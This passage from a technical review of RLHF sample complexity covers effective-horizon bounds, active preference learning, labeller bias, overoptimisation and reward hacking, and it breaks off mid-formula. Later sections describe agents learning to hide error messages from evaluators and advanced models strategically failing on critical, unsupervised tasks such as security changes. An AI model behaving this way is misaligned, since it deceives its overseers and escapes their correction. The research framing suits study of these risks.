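A good ranking also doesn't guarantee that rescaling will make a bound accurate. If a bound always equalled the cube of the true count, its rank correlation would be perfect, but no single correction factor would work for both small and large counts. Rescaling works only if the bound is off by a similar factor on each problem, which neither column of the table measures.

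The effective horizon does reasonably well on both measures. It is also the best of the five at predicting whether PPO will succeed. Given one environment that PPO solved and one it didn't, it identifies the solved one 92 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for the UCB bound and 57 percent for the worst-case bound. Its rank correlation with DQN's step counts is 0.74, and its error factor is 67.

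Each of the five bounds applies to an algorithm that is easier to analyse than PPO or DQN, and none is proven for PPO or DQN themselves. The comparison tests whether the same features make an environment hard for both kinds of algorithm. DQN's step count was a better guide than the bounds to how many steps PPO needed. It was typically within a factor of 2.3 of PPO's, and it ranked the environments almost as well as the effective horizon did. A developer who can do a trial run therefore gets a better estimate of the number of steps from it than from any of these bounds.

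Laidlaw and colleagues also tested how well the bounds predict the effect of adding rewards for progress, such as opening a door. They made 77 versions of the MiniGrid environments with these extra rewards and compared the predicted change in step count with the actual one. Bounds that ignore rewards always predict no change, so they had zero correlation with the actual changes, although their error factors were the smallest, at 1.3 for PPO and 1.9 for DQN. The effective horizon had error factors of 2.4 for PPO and 12 for DQN, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.35. Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that it accurately captures the effect of the extra rewards, which seems too strong. The planning window did better for DQN, with a correlation of 0.70 and the same error factor.

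### Limits of the measure

The effective horizon treats each step of an episode as a separate problem, so it can't account for generalisation, where an agent uses what it learned in one state in other, similar states. In a 30-step version of Pong, Laidlaw and colleagues put the bound at roughly 5 billion steps, although the effective horizon they list for the game, 14.9, would give about 350 trillion. GORP took over 80 million steps, while PPO and DQN took fewer than 500,000, probably because an agent that has learned to hit the ball once can do it again in later rounds. This is a serious limitation for anyone hoping to use such a measure on language models, since the whole purpose of a reward model is to generalise from a limited number of labels.

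The calculation also needs the complete table of states, actions and rewards, and anyone who has that table can compute the optimal policy directly, without reinforcement learning. The effective horizon can therefore help explain why an algorithm succeeded, but it can't help estimate in advance how many samples an algorithm will need in an environment whose table is unknown.

The evidence may also somewhat overstate how well the measure works, because Laidlaw and colleagues tested it on the same BRIDGE environments in which they discovered the random-play property. The measure had no parameters to fit to the step counts, which limits the problem, but new games would be a stronger test. They also tried seven full-length Atari games, but could not build tables or calculate bounds for them. GORP did better than both PPO and DQN in two of those games and better than one of them in three more.

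### Random environments and language models

Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, extended the theory to environments with chance events. They added noise to the BRIDGE environments by giving the previous action a 25 percent chance of repeating at each step. GORP, which learns a fixed list of actions, solved only 26 of the 155 noisy versions. A new algorithm, SQIRL, trains a neural network to predict the rewards that follow each action under random play, which lets it use experience from one state in another. SQIRL solved 69, compared with 96 for PPO and 76 for DQN.

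Among the environments that both solved, SQIRL's step counts had a rank correlation of 0.83 with PPO's, and SQIRL typically needed 1.38 times as many steps. This is good evidence that the same environments are hard for both algorithms. But the comparison uses only measured step counts, so unlike the first study, it doesn't test a calculated bound. The bound for SQIRL includes an unstated constant and a measure of the complexity of the functions it can learn. For a large neural network, that measure could make the bound as loose as the VC bounds in supervised learning.

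The random-play property also holds for one kind of language-model training. In *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied mathematics problems that reward only a correct final answer. They proved that choosing the token with the highest value under random play is optimal for the same reason as in MiniGrid, since a positive value means that a correct answer is still possible.

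The theorem doesn't give the number of samples needed to estimate those values, which would be impractically large for random text. If only one 20-token answer is correct and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, a random attempt succeeds about once in 10⁹⁴ tries. He and colleagues instead sample from a pretrained model. On three mathematics competitions, their 8-billion-parameter model scored an average of 8.2 percentage points higher than the best rival method. The result shows that their method works, but it also depends on what the model learned in pretraining, which the theorem doesn't account for.

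### Preference learning

No one seems to have published a test like BRIDGE for learning from human preferences, but theorists have proved bounds that such a test could use. The bound in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) grows as 1/gap², where the gap measures how clearly people's choices favour the best action. A test could also use the guarantee in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) analyses how reward differences and connectivity change when developers build comparisons around the best of N answers.

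A researcher would need to know the true rewards to calculate the gap or the reward differences for a real task, but developers collect labels to learn those rewards. The tables in BRIDGE included the true rewards for games, but nobody can list every possible answer to a prompt along with its true reward. A similar test for human feedback would have to start with tasks whose rewards are already known.

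## How the choice of questions changes the number of labels

Most of the bounds so far assume that a developer doesn't choose which pairs people compare. In practice, a developer can generate many answers to a prompt and pay for a judgement on just one pair. Active preference learning uses earlier labels to choose that pair. It can require far fewer labels, although no theorem gives the size of the reduction for a language model.

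### What one label can teach

Suppose two reward functions fit the labels collected so far. If both predict that people will choose answer A over answer B 95 percent of the time, a label on that pair can't distinguish them. The same is true if both predict 50 percent, even though nobody can guess the outcome. A label is useful when the predictions differ, for example when one function predicts 90 percent and the other predicts 10 percent. If the two functions were equally likely beforehand, that label makes one of them nine times as likely as the other.

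A comparison is informative when its outcome is uncertain because the reward is unknown, not because people are inconsistent. Predictable comparisons also reveal little about the size of a reward difference, because the Bradley-Terry curve is nearly flat when the difference is large. About 38 labels on two answers whose rewards differ by 5 provide as much information as one label on an evenly matched pair.

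### Dueling bandits and experimental design

Theorists often treat the choice of pairs as a dueling bandit problem. In each round, the learner picks two options and sees only which one wins. It has to balance trying options that look good against trying ones it has little data on. With language models, each round starts with a prompt and the options are answers to it.

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, tested four ways of choosing two answers for labelling:

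- Passive exploration takes two answers at random from the language model.
- Boltzmann exploration generates 100 answers and favours those with high predicted rewards.
- Infomax uses a collection of reward models that all fit the labels, and picks the pair of answers for which their predicted choices vary most.
- Double Thompson sampling picks a reward model at random from the collection and takes its top answer, then repeats this until it has a second, different answer.

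Infomax can waste labels on comparing two clearly poor answers if the reward models leave it uncertain which is worse. Double Thompson sampling concentrates labels on answers that might be the best.

Optimal experimental design, from statistics, is another approach. When the reward is linear in an answer's features, let x be the difference between the feature vectors of two answers. The learner sums xxᵀ over all labelled pairs and adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to get a matrix V. The larger the determinant of V, the smaller the volume of reward weights that remain plausible. A D-optimal design is the set of comparisons that maximizes this determinant.

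For example, suppose 99 labelled pairs differ by 1 in one feature and a single pair differs by 1 in another. If the added multiple of the identity matrix is 1, the determinant is 100 × 2. Another comparison of the common kind would raise it by 1 percent, while one of the rare kind would raise it by 50 percent. In the four-answer example from Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, where a single mistaken label misled the learner, following this rule would have meant collecting more labels on the neglected pair.

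Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, apply this to agents that learn from comparisons of whole runs. Their algorithm collects a batch of unlabelled pairs, then repeatedly adds the pair that most increases the determinant of V. It stops when the determinant reaches the value that labelling every pair once would give. People can label the chosen pairs in parallel, which is much more practical than choosing each question after the previous answer. But V depends only on the features, so the rule gives a pair whose label is easy to predict as much weight as a close one.

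In the worst case, choosing questions well saves few labels. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Sekhari and colleagues that an algorithm needs on the order of T labels over T rounds to keep its regret to the order of √T. But on a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, the version of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' method that uses experimental design to choose questions achieved the highest reward with far fewer labels than the versions without it. The labels came from the task's true reward, so this result doesn't show how well the method works with human labellers.

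### How optimistic exploration can get stuck

Many bandit algorithms are optimistic, meaning that they treat an uncertain option as if its reward were the highest the data allow. This works well when trying an option reveals its reward, but a comparison reveals only a difference between two rewards. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) construct cases where optimism leads to the wrong comparisons.

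In one example, a good answer has reward 1, two poor answers have reward 0, and the reference model gives all three equally often. The algorithm VPO draws both answers for each comparison from its current policy. It estimates how good an answer might be relative to a fixed benchmark, here mostly the good answer. If the first comparison is between the two poor answers, no label connects them to the benchmark, so the labels don't rule out that either is far better than it. The optimistic fit then gives the good answer a reward of 0 and at least one poor answer the maximum. VPO keeps comparing the poor answers with each other, which can't correct the mistake.

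Let r_max be the largest reward the algorithm allows and β the weight of the KL penalty. Li and Yan prove that, with a probability of at least 16 percent, the policy falls short of the best one by at least 0.5 in every round after the first, up to round

½ · e^(r_max/β)

Over that period the regret grows linearly with the number of rounds. If r_max/β is 10, the period is about 11,000 rounds. Li and Yan note that the best β for InstructGPT was about 0.01 to 0.02. With β at 0.02 and r_max at 1, the period is about 2.6 × 10²¹ rounds, far more than anyone could label.

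Drawing one of the two answers from the reference model, as two related algorithms do, is an obvious repair, but it can produce predictable comparisons instead. Suppose the reference model nearly always gives an answer with reward 0 and occasionally gives answers with rewards 10 and 8. Against the usual answer, the best answer loses about one comparison in 22,000 and the second best about one in 3,000. Thousands of labels may therefore not show which of these two is better, although people comparing them directly would choose the best one 88 percent of the time. The lower bound here is much weaker, guaranteeing a loss of only 0.01 with probability at least 1/64.

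Li and Yan's algorithm compares an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy, so the answer used for comparison improves during training. Its regret over T rounds grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), with no exponential factors. Halving the average regret per round takes about four times as many rounds when β is near zero and eight times as many when β is 1. However, the theorem covers only a single prompt with a fixed list of answers, and the bound grows with at least the square of the number of answers, so it would be far too large to use for text.

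### Why greedy sampling can still be enough

Wu and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion for online learning. Their greedy algorithm has no bonus for uncertainty. It fits a reward to the labels, computes the best policy for that reward under the KL penalty, and compares an answer from this policy with one from the reference model. For rewards between 0 and 1, the regret is at most of the order of

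e^(1/β) · d_E · log(NT/δ)

where d_E is a version of the eluder dimension and N is the number of candidate reward functions. The regret grows only logarithmically with T, so the average loss per round eventually becomes negligible.

This is compatible with Li and Yan's result because their bound includes the factor e^(1/β). Even an algorithm that lost 0.5 in every round would satisfy the bound for roughly e^(1/β) rounds, which is about as long as VPO can stay stuck when r_max is 1. The theorem therefore guarantees very little over that period.

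Li and Yan's lower bounds also apply only to particular optimistic algorithms. In the case with one good answer and two poor ones, greedy sampling would draw the good answer from the reference model about a third of the time and soon learn its value. Wu and colleagues' theorem does not cover the case with rewards of 0, 8 and 10, because it assumes that rewards differ by at most 1, which means that no answer wins more than 73 percent of its comparisons.

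Greedy sampling is therefore enough to get the logarithmic rate, but it may need an impractical number of labels. It had slightly higher regret than the optimistic algorithms in Wu and colleagues' simulations, which used six possible answers and set β to 1. That setting makes the exponential factor only 2.7, so the simulations don't cover the small values of β that developers use.

Developers can also combine labels on new questions with labels they already have. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, add a random sample of old labels to the new ones in each round. They prove that, for a class of linear problems, this can take fewer labels than the lower bounds for either source alone. A lower bound for offline learning therefore doesn't apply to a developer who can collect some labels online.

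### A tenfold gain with simulated labels

In March 2026, Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a much larger reduction in the number of labels needed than most earlier experiments had found. They started from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had been trained to follow instructions but had not been through RLHF. They tested four methods, using 200,000 training prompts with one comparison each.

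| Method | Source of the answers | Pair labelled | Model updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | Random pair | After all labels |
| Periodic | Most recent model | Random pair | Every 25,600 labels |
| Online | Current model | Random pair from 16 answers | Every 64 labels |
| Information-directed | Current model | Most informative pair from 16 answers | Every 64 labels |

To find the most informative pair, the researchers gave the reward model 100 extra heads, small networks that turn its internal representation of an answer into a score. Each head combined a fixed random part with a part that learned from the labels, so the heads' predictions differed at first and moved closer together where the labels had made the preferred answer clear. For each of the 120 possible pairs among 16 answers, the method computed the variance of the predicted choice across the heads. It then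 selected the pair with the highest variance for labeling, which is the infomax rule.

One prompt asked whether a comment expressed a negative or a positive sentiment. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", because a label would mostly be about wording. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", where a label would help the reward model learn which answer is correct.

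With fewer than 20,000 labels, the information-directed method matched the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. This tenfold gain comes from the whole method, not just the choice of pairs. The method also collected labels on answers from a continually updated model, and Asghari and colleagues added a small positive constant to the training signal for every answer. This correction prevented the collapse that earlier online algorithms had suffered after improving for a while.

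A reward model supplied the labels in this experiment in place of people. It was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger Google model, and trained on real human feedback. It scored each answer and drew a choice at random from the Bradley-Terry model, so the labels exactly satisfied the learner's assumption. The same reward model measured the win rates on 1,000 new prompts. If the language model had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes, its win rate would have risen.

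The result is good evidence that the method can reduce the number of labels needed when choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. The reduction could be quite different with human labellers. It may also depend on the size of the language model, since Hou, Du and colleagues found that RLHF helped a larger model less.

### The projected thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues also expect one million labels collected with their method to match a billion collected offline. Nobody has run that experiment. The projection comes from fitting a curve to each method's win rates:

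w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

Here w is the win rate after n labels, a is the number of labels at which the curve passes 50 percent, and b controls how quickly the remaining losses shrink. Setting the two curves equal gives the number of offline labels needed to reach the same win rate as n labels from the new method. That number grows as n raised to the power b_new/b_offline.

If the gain is exactly ten at 20,000 labels and a thousand at one million, this ratio must be about 2.2. The projection is very sensitive to this ratio. Starting from the same tenfold gain, a ratio of 2 would give a gain of 500 at one million labels, and a ratio of 1.5 would give 71. If both methods had the same exponent, the gain would stay at ten.

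The offline curve would also have to stay accurate out to 5,000 times as many labels as the experiment used. Both curves assume that the win rate keeps rising towards 100 percent, which may not happen with a model of fixed capacity. Dwaracherla and colleagues found that all the curves in their experiment seemed to level off, and they attributed this to the limited capacity of their reward models. The gain could be far below a thousand if the new method levelled off first. If offline training levelled off first, it might never match the new method, however many labels it used. The thousandfold figure is therefore too speculative to use in a budget.

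### Earlier gains and human preference data

According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier work on active exploration reported gains of two to five times, on a much narrower range of prompts. But their own group had already reported a larger gain in 2024, when Dwaracherla and colleagues found that double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth of the 30,000 labels that passive exploration used to reach the same performance. Those labels were simulated too, and the language model never changed. It generated 100 answers to each test prompt, and the reward model picked the best.

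Infomax did very well early in the 2024 experiment but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. The 2026 method still uses infomax, and double Thompson sampling was not among the four methods tested. Infomax may work better when the language model improves during training, because fewer of the candidate answers are poor, but the 2026 experiment doesn't test this. Christiano, Leike and colleagues used a similar variance rule in 2017 and found that it hurt performance on some tasks.

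The targeted labelling method from Xu and colleagues, described earlier, looks for pairs that an AI judge probably labelled wrongly, rather than pairs on which several reward models differ. On Anthropic's human preference data, human labels on 6 percent of the pairs raised the reward model's accuracy to 89.6 percent, compared with 74.7 percent for the AI judge, GPT-4o. On OpenAI's summary preference data, human labels on 7 percent of the pairs raised it from 78.8 to 88.0 percent.

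The same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs raised accuracy by only about one point on Anthropic's data and two on the summaries. The judge was already right about three quarters of the time, so checking a random 6 percent of its labels would correct only about 1.5 percent of the dataset.

Xu and colleagues' results depended on finding the right pairs, but also on repeating the human-labelled pairs in the training data and leaving out some of the doubtful AI labels. In a smaller experiment on Anthropic's data without these last two steps, five rounds of targeted labelling raised accuracy from 75.0 to 75.8 percent. With them, accuracy reached 87.7 percent.

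These accuracies are surprisingly high for ordinary human labels. If labellers choose independently and agree as often as OpenAI's researchers did on summaries, even a perfect model could predict at most 84 percent of their individual choices. The labels in this test were probably more consistent, so the saving may be smaller with typical labellers.

Choosing questions carefully may also reduce working time by less than it reduces the number of labels. Judging between substantially different answers can take longer when the choice is close than when it is obvious. If the chosen comparisons took three times as long, using a tenth as many labels would reduce the hours only to about a third. Online collection also requires labellers to be available throughout training. With batches of 64, collecting 20,000 labels means updating the model more than 300 times and waiting for people before each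 update.

### What the theory predicted

The theorems partly predicted how the methods would rank. They require the data to cover the answers that a good policy gives, which is a reason to expect labels on the current model's answers to be more useful than labels on the starting model's, and the experiments confirmed this. But online training kept its advantage only with the added constant in the training signal, and none of the theorems discussed here addresses the collapse that the constant prevents.

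The theorems were less useful for deciding how to choose pairs. Choosing pairs by uncertainty improved performance considerably in Asghari and colleagues' experiment, although Wu and colleagues' result might suggest that a developer can ignore uncertainty. Both findings can hold because a method can save many labels without changing the long-run rate. No theorem here explains why double Thompson sampling beat infomax in 2024 or predicts whether it would do so again with the 2026 training method.

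The theorems didn't predict the size of the gain, because their unstated constants and coverage terms allow a factor of two, ten or a hundred. The rates don't explain a growing gain either. The standard bounds for offline and online learning both fall as 1/√n without a KL penalty, and both can fall as 1/n with one. If both methods improve at the same rate, the gain stays constant, but the thousandfold projection requires one exponent to be more than twice the other.

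The premise that methods change little is therefore doubtful over several years. If the tenfold gain holds with human labellers, a budget based on an offline learning curve would be about ten times too high for a developer who switched to the new method. The offline bounds would still be true, but only of a method the developer no longer used. Between 2024 and 2026, the DeepMind group changed its rule for choosing pairs and began updating the language model during labelling. One possible next step it lists is choosing the prompts as well as the answers. A forecast covering several years has to allow for such changes, which a sample complexity bound for today's method can't predict.

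## Errors that more labels do not remove

The error in a learned reward comes from sampling error and bias. Sampling error arises because the number of labels is limited, and it shrinks as labels accumulate. Bias is the gap between what the learner would conclude from unlimited labels and the truth. Sample complexity theorems usually bound the sampling error and assume no bias. The first of the five premises, that a small ε means the model behaves as people intend, depends on that assumption.

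### A confident wrong answer

Suppose a question has a correct answer that expresses some doubt and a wrong one that sounds certain. In this invented example, labellers who can't check the facts choose the wrong answer 60 percent of the time, but would choose it only 10 percent of the time if they knew the facts. The correct answer has about a 15 percent chance of winning the majority of 25 labels, a 2 percent chance with 101 labels, and less than a one-in-a-billion chance with 1,001. More labels therefore make the learner more likely to end up with the wrong reward.

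If the learner estimates how often informed people would choose the wrong answer, its mean squared error after n labels is

(0.6 − 0.1)² + 0.6 · 0.4 / n

The typical error is 50.2 percentage points with 100 labels and 50.0 with 10,000. At a dollar a label, the developer pays an extra $9,900 to reduce the error by 0.2 points.

Training then makes the problem worse. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a wrong answer that wins 60 percent of comparisons gets a reward 0.41 higher than the right answer. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often and the KL penalty weight β is 0.1, the best policy for the learned reward gives the wrong answer 98 percent of the time.

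None of this contradicts the linear bound from Zhu, Jordan and Jiao. Their θ* is whatever reward explains the labellers' choices, and the learner approaches it at the rate the theorem gives, whether or not developers want that reward.

### Labellers who make mistakes

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, put labeller error into the bound itself. In each of T rounds, m labellers compare a run of the current policy with a run of a fixed reference policy. An ideal labeller would prefer the new run with some probability, and each real labeller's probability may differ from the ideal one. For any one labeller, these differences add up to at most ω over all the rounds. Regret here is the total loss in the ideal probability of being preferred. For every method there is some problem on which the regret is at least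 of the order of

max( √(T/m), ω )

An algorithm by Shi and colleagues comes close to this, with regret of the order of √(T/m) + ω.

Over 10,000 rounds, √(T/m) is 100 with one labeller and 10 with a hundred. If each labeller is off by one percentage point on average, ω is 100 in both cases. Ignoring constants, a hundred times as many labels therefore reduces the sum from 200 to 110, and adding more labellers cannot bring it below 100. If the average deviation stays the same as training continues, ω grows in proportion to T, so the guaranteed loss per round never falls below a fixed level.

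The lower bound assumes the errors fall where they do the most damage, so a real one-point deviation may add much less regret. But it can add more if the developer ignores it. Shi and colleagues construct a case where a standard method that treats every label as unbiased has regret of the order of ω√T. With ω at 10 and one labeller over 10,000 rounds, that is 1,000, compared with 110 for their algorithm, which gives less weight to rounds where its estimate of the comparison is still very uncertain. Their algorithm can't remove ω, because people who are fooled by confidence can give exactly the same labels as people who value it.

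Labellers who judge sensibly can also mislead the learner if they see only part of what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) describes an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 1 and a failed one 0, and labellers believe that a log without errors means success 80 percent of the time. They then score a failed installation at 0.8 if the error is hidden and 0 if it is visible. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF learns these scores exactly and trains the agent to hide its errors.

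Lang and colleagues prove that a policy that looks best to such labellers but isn't truly optimal must make its performance look better than it is, sacrifice real performance to make a good impression, or both. The result requires that the same events always produce the same observations.

A developer could try to correct for this by modelling what labellers believe. When the beliefs are known, comparisons sometimes determine the true total reward of each run, up to a constant. In other cases, many different rewards still fit the comparisons, and acting on the wrong one can cause arbitrarily high regret. This analysis assumes that labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model given their beliefs, an assumption Lang and colleagues call optimistic.

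### People who want different things

Comparisons can mislead even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose 60 percent of users value answer A at 0.4 and answer B at 0, while the other 40 percent value B at 1 and A at 0. B has the higher average value, 0.40 against 0.24. Each person chooses by the Bradley-Terry model, with differences in value multiplied by κ (kappa), which measures how consistent people are. If κ is 5, B's supporters pick B 99.3 percent of the time. A still wins 53 percent of all comparisons, and with enough labels RLHF settles on A. A strong preference produces hardly more votes than a moderate one, so the labels don't show that B's supporters care much more.

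Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call the ratio between the best possible average value and the value achieved the distortion. In the example it is 1.67. They calculate it in the limit of infinitely many comparisons, so none of it is sampling error. If each person gives only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(κ/2) · (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ))

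for some population. This is 1.08 at κ = 1 and 2.53 at κ = 5, which means that in the worst case users get 39 percent of the achievable average value. The bound gets worse as people become more consistent, because consistent choices carry less information about strength of preference.

The choice of method still matters. For large κ, the worst-case distortion of RLHF is at least about κ, twice the minimum. If the policy must also stay within a fixed KL divergence of the reference model, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in κ. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats on average, keeps the distortion at about κ/2 in both settings. The lower bounds for RLHF and Nash learning hold even if each person makes several comparisons. These are worst cases over all possible populations, so Gölz and colleagues' theorems don't give the distortion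 for any actual product's users.

Disagreement also undermines realizability, the assumption that the learner's class contains the true reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) notes that a single reward model may be unable to describe a population's choices even if the Bradley-Terry model describes every individual's. When it can't, theorems that assume realizability don't apply to the population, even if they apply to each person separately.

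One response is to let people say that two options are incomparable, for instance because one is faster and the other safer. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) analyse such labels in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*. Part of their error bound shrinks with more data, and part remains because the fitting problem is non-convex, so the fitting procedure may stop at a poor solution. They also prove that with two or more objectives, no model meeting their basic requirements for such answers can make the problem convex. The extra answer gives the developer useful information about conflicts, but the developer loses the convergence guarantee that ordinary comparisons have.

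### Rewards that comparisons cannot identify

Suppose a single labeller sees everything and follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies which features of the reward would remain unknown after infinitely many comparisons.

Comparisons of whole runs don't fully determine how the reward is divided among a run's steps. If one reward function adds 5 points when an agent enters a room and subtracts them when it leaves, complete runs can have the same totals as under a function without these adjustments. This ambiguity is harmless because both functions have the same optimal policies. Comparisons also provide no information about steps that can't occur in the training environment, which is harmless only until the environment changes. If developers train an assistant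 without access to a payment system and then give it access, the labels don't constrain the learned reward for making a payment.

Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result for some other kinds of data, including demonstrations of good behaviour. Where actions have different effects in the new environment, the learned reward for those actions can be anything. The theorem does not apply to noisy comparisons of short clips, because they reveal more about the reward.

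But that favourable result assumes that people can compare clips of any length, including an empty clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes what goes wrong without this assumption in tasks that end when the agent succeeds or fails. Suppose an agent in a maze loses 1 point per step until it finds the exit. Adding 2 points to every step leaves the difference between any two ten-step clips unchanged, so labellers would make the same choices. But the agent now gains 1 point per step and does best by never leaving. The same problem arises for an AI agent that decides when to stop working. Adding a constant to the reward makes no difference for a chatbot that gives one answer per prompt, so the problem matters mainly for agents that act over many steps.

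### Optimising against a learned reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when training moves a model away from the labelled answers, using an early RLHF system built on GPT-3. A reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human labellers, and its score, the gold reward, counted as the truth. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimised language models against them. The gold reward rose at first and then fell, even as the smaller models' scores kept rising. They call this overoptimisation. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold reward followed

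best of n answers: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·ln d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b), and at twice that distance it is back where it started.

Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Beyond that point, more data raised the gold reward and reduced the decline. Training once on four times as many labels improved the results, but training four times on the same labels didn't. Because the labels were correct by definition, the decline comes from poor coverage rather than labeller bias. Gao and colleagues warn that their setup leaves out any difference between what people choose and what they want.

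How quickly labels help was unclear until Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a ceiling on the improvement in true reward that n comparisons can support:

σ · √( 2 · min( D, ln(1 + 2pn) ) )

Here σ is the spread of rewards among answers, D is the largest KL divergence allowed, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1 and D isn't the constraint, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by 37 percent. Doubling the ceiling from there would take about 6 × 10²² comparisons.

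That number isn't a forecast, because the proof treats every answer's reward as independent, so a label on one answer gives no information about unlabelled answers. Real reward models do generalise, but experiments still produced a curve of the same shape. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the labeller and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest model, the square root of ln n explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the best true reward reached, compared with 80.3 percent for √n. Plain ln n explained 99.0 percent, so the exact formula is uncertain, but both imply steeply diminishing returns. The trend persisted when label noise reversed a third of the choices. Human labellers and full reinforcement learning remain untested.

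The formula also suggests that developers should let the KL divergence grow only logarithmically with the number of comparisons. Doubling the labels then allows about 0.7 nats more divergence.

Changing the algorithm doesn't avoid overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as direct preference optimization, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for the true reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports the same pattern when developers leave the model unchanged and use a reward model to select among its answers.

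A reward model with a very small average error can still produce a bad policy, as in the four-answer example from Zhu and colleagues. Suppose a model's ordinary answers all have a reward of 0, and one answer in a million has a true reward of −1 that the reward model scores as +1. The root-mean-square error over the model's answers is only 0.002. With a KL weight β of 0.1, the best policy for the learned reward gives the bad answer about 2 percent of the time. With β at 0.05, the best policy gives the bad answer 99.8 percent of the time, and the average true reward drops by nearly a full point. The mistake would hardly change the reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) also distinguishes such accuracy from the performance of a model trained against the reward.

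In that example a heavier penalty solves the problem. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a heavier penalty can fail if errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are not extremely rare. Suppose the chance that an answer is overrated by more than t points is 1/t². A policy that gives answers overrated by more than 1,000 points in 1 percent of cases gains at least 10 points of learned reward, for a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats. A policy that gives answers overrated by more than a million points in one case out of 100,000 also gains at least 10 points, for a divergence of only 0.00015 nats. Policies that give even more overrated answers, even more rarely, can make the learned reward arbitrarily high at almost no penalty, while the true quality stays near that of the starting model.

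If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, relaxing the penalty instead raises true quality without limit. Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available reward models and found that the rewards mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for high-scoring strings, but the best one was so improbable that using it 1 percent of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise reward by about 0.02 points. The heavy-tailed failure therefore looks more like a risk for future reward models than a problem in these two. The result for light-tailed errors is also in doubt, since Kwa and colleagues say that independence seems not to hold in practice.

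Two rewards are unhackable if no change of policy raises one while lowering the other. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a more general theorem that, if every randomised policy is available, two rewards are unhackable only if one is constant or both rank all policies identically. The theorem shows that a harmful change of policy exists, but not that training would find it or how much harm it would do.

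A forecast depends partly on whether more capable models find such changes more easily. Gao and colleagues compared two sizes of language model and saw nearly the same overoptimisation in both. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* also cites experiments where more capable agents often reached higher learned reward but lower true reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives conditions under which almost any objective that scores outcomes leads to catastrophe once the agent is capable enough. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount gives valuable results. If those conditions hold, a label budget adequate for one model could be too small for its successor on the same task.

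### Failures in the worst places

A guarantee about average behaviour can miss the failures that matter most, even if the labels are perfect. A typical guarantee in learning theory is that a model will behave well in a fraction 1 − ε of cases drawn at random. The alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that this treats the remaining failures as randomly distributed too. In the worst case for safety, a sufficiently advanced model could "strategically control the failures".

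Suppose a guarantee allows a failure rate ε of 0.1 percent, and a model carries out a million tasks. Of these, 100 are critical, such as changes to the security settings of the computers it runs on. If failures occur at random at rate ε, the expected number of critical failures is 0.1. A model that fails selectively can fail on all 100 critical tasks with an overall failure rate of 0.01 percent, a tenth of ε.

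Making ε small enough to exclude this takes a lot of testing. To show by testing random tasks that the model fails fewer than 1 percent of critical tasks, a developer has to show that its overall failure rate is below one in a million, which by the 3/n rule takes 3 million tests without a failure. Testing 300 critical tasks without a failure would be enough if the developer could identify them in advance and the model couldn't distinguish a test from real use.

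Labeller bias can hide rare failures even when tests include them. UK AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* describes AI systems that misbehave only in the rare cases where human supervision will predictably fail to catch them. If a test includes one of these cases, the labeller will mark the behaviour as good, so the recorded failure rate can be zero however many tests are run. UK AISI lists as an open problem how to estimate the probability of events too rare to find by random sampling.

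A model needn't have done worse in training to behave like this. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that two networks can perform equally well on the training data and still generalise differently. In the Bayesian theory they draw on, a kind of solution becomes less probable as the following quantity grows:

n·ℓ + λ·ln n

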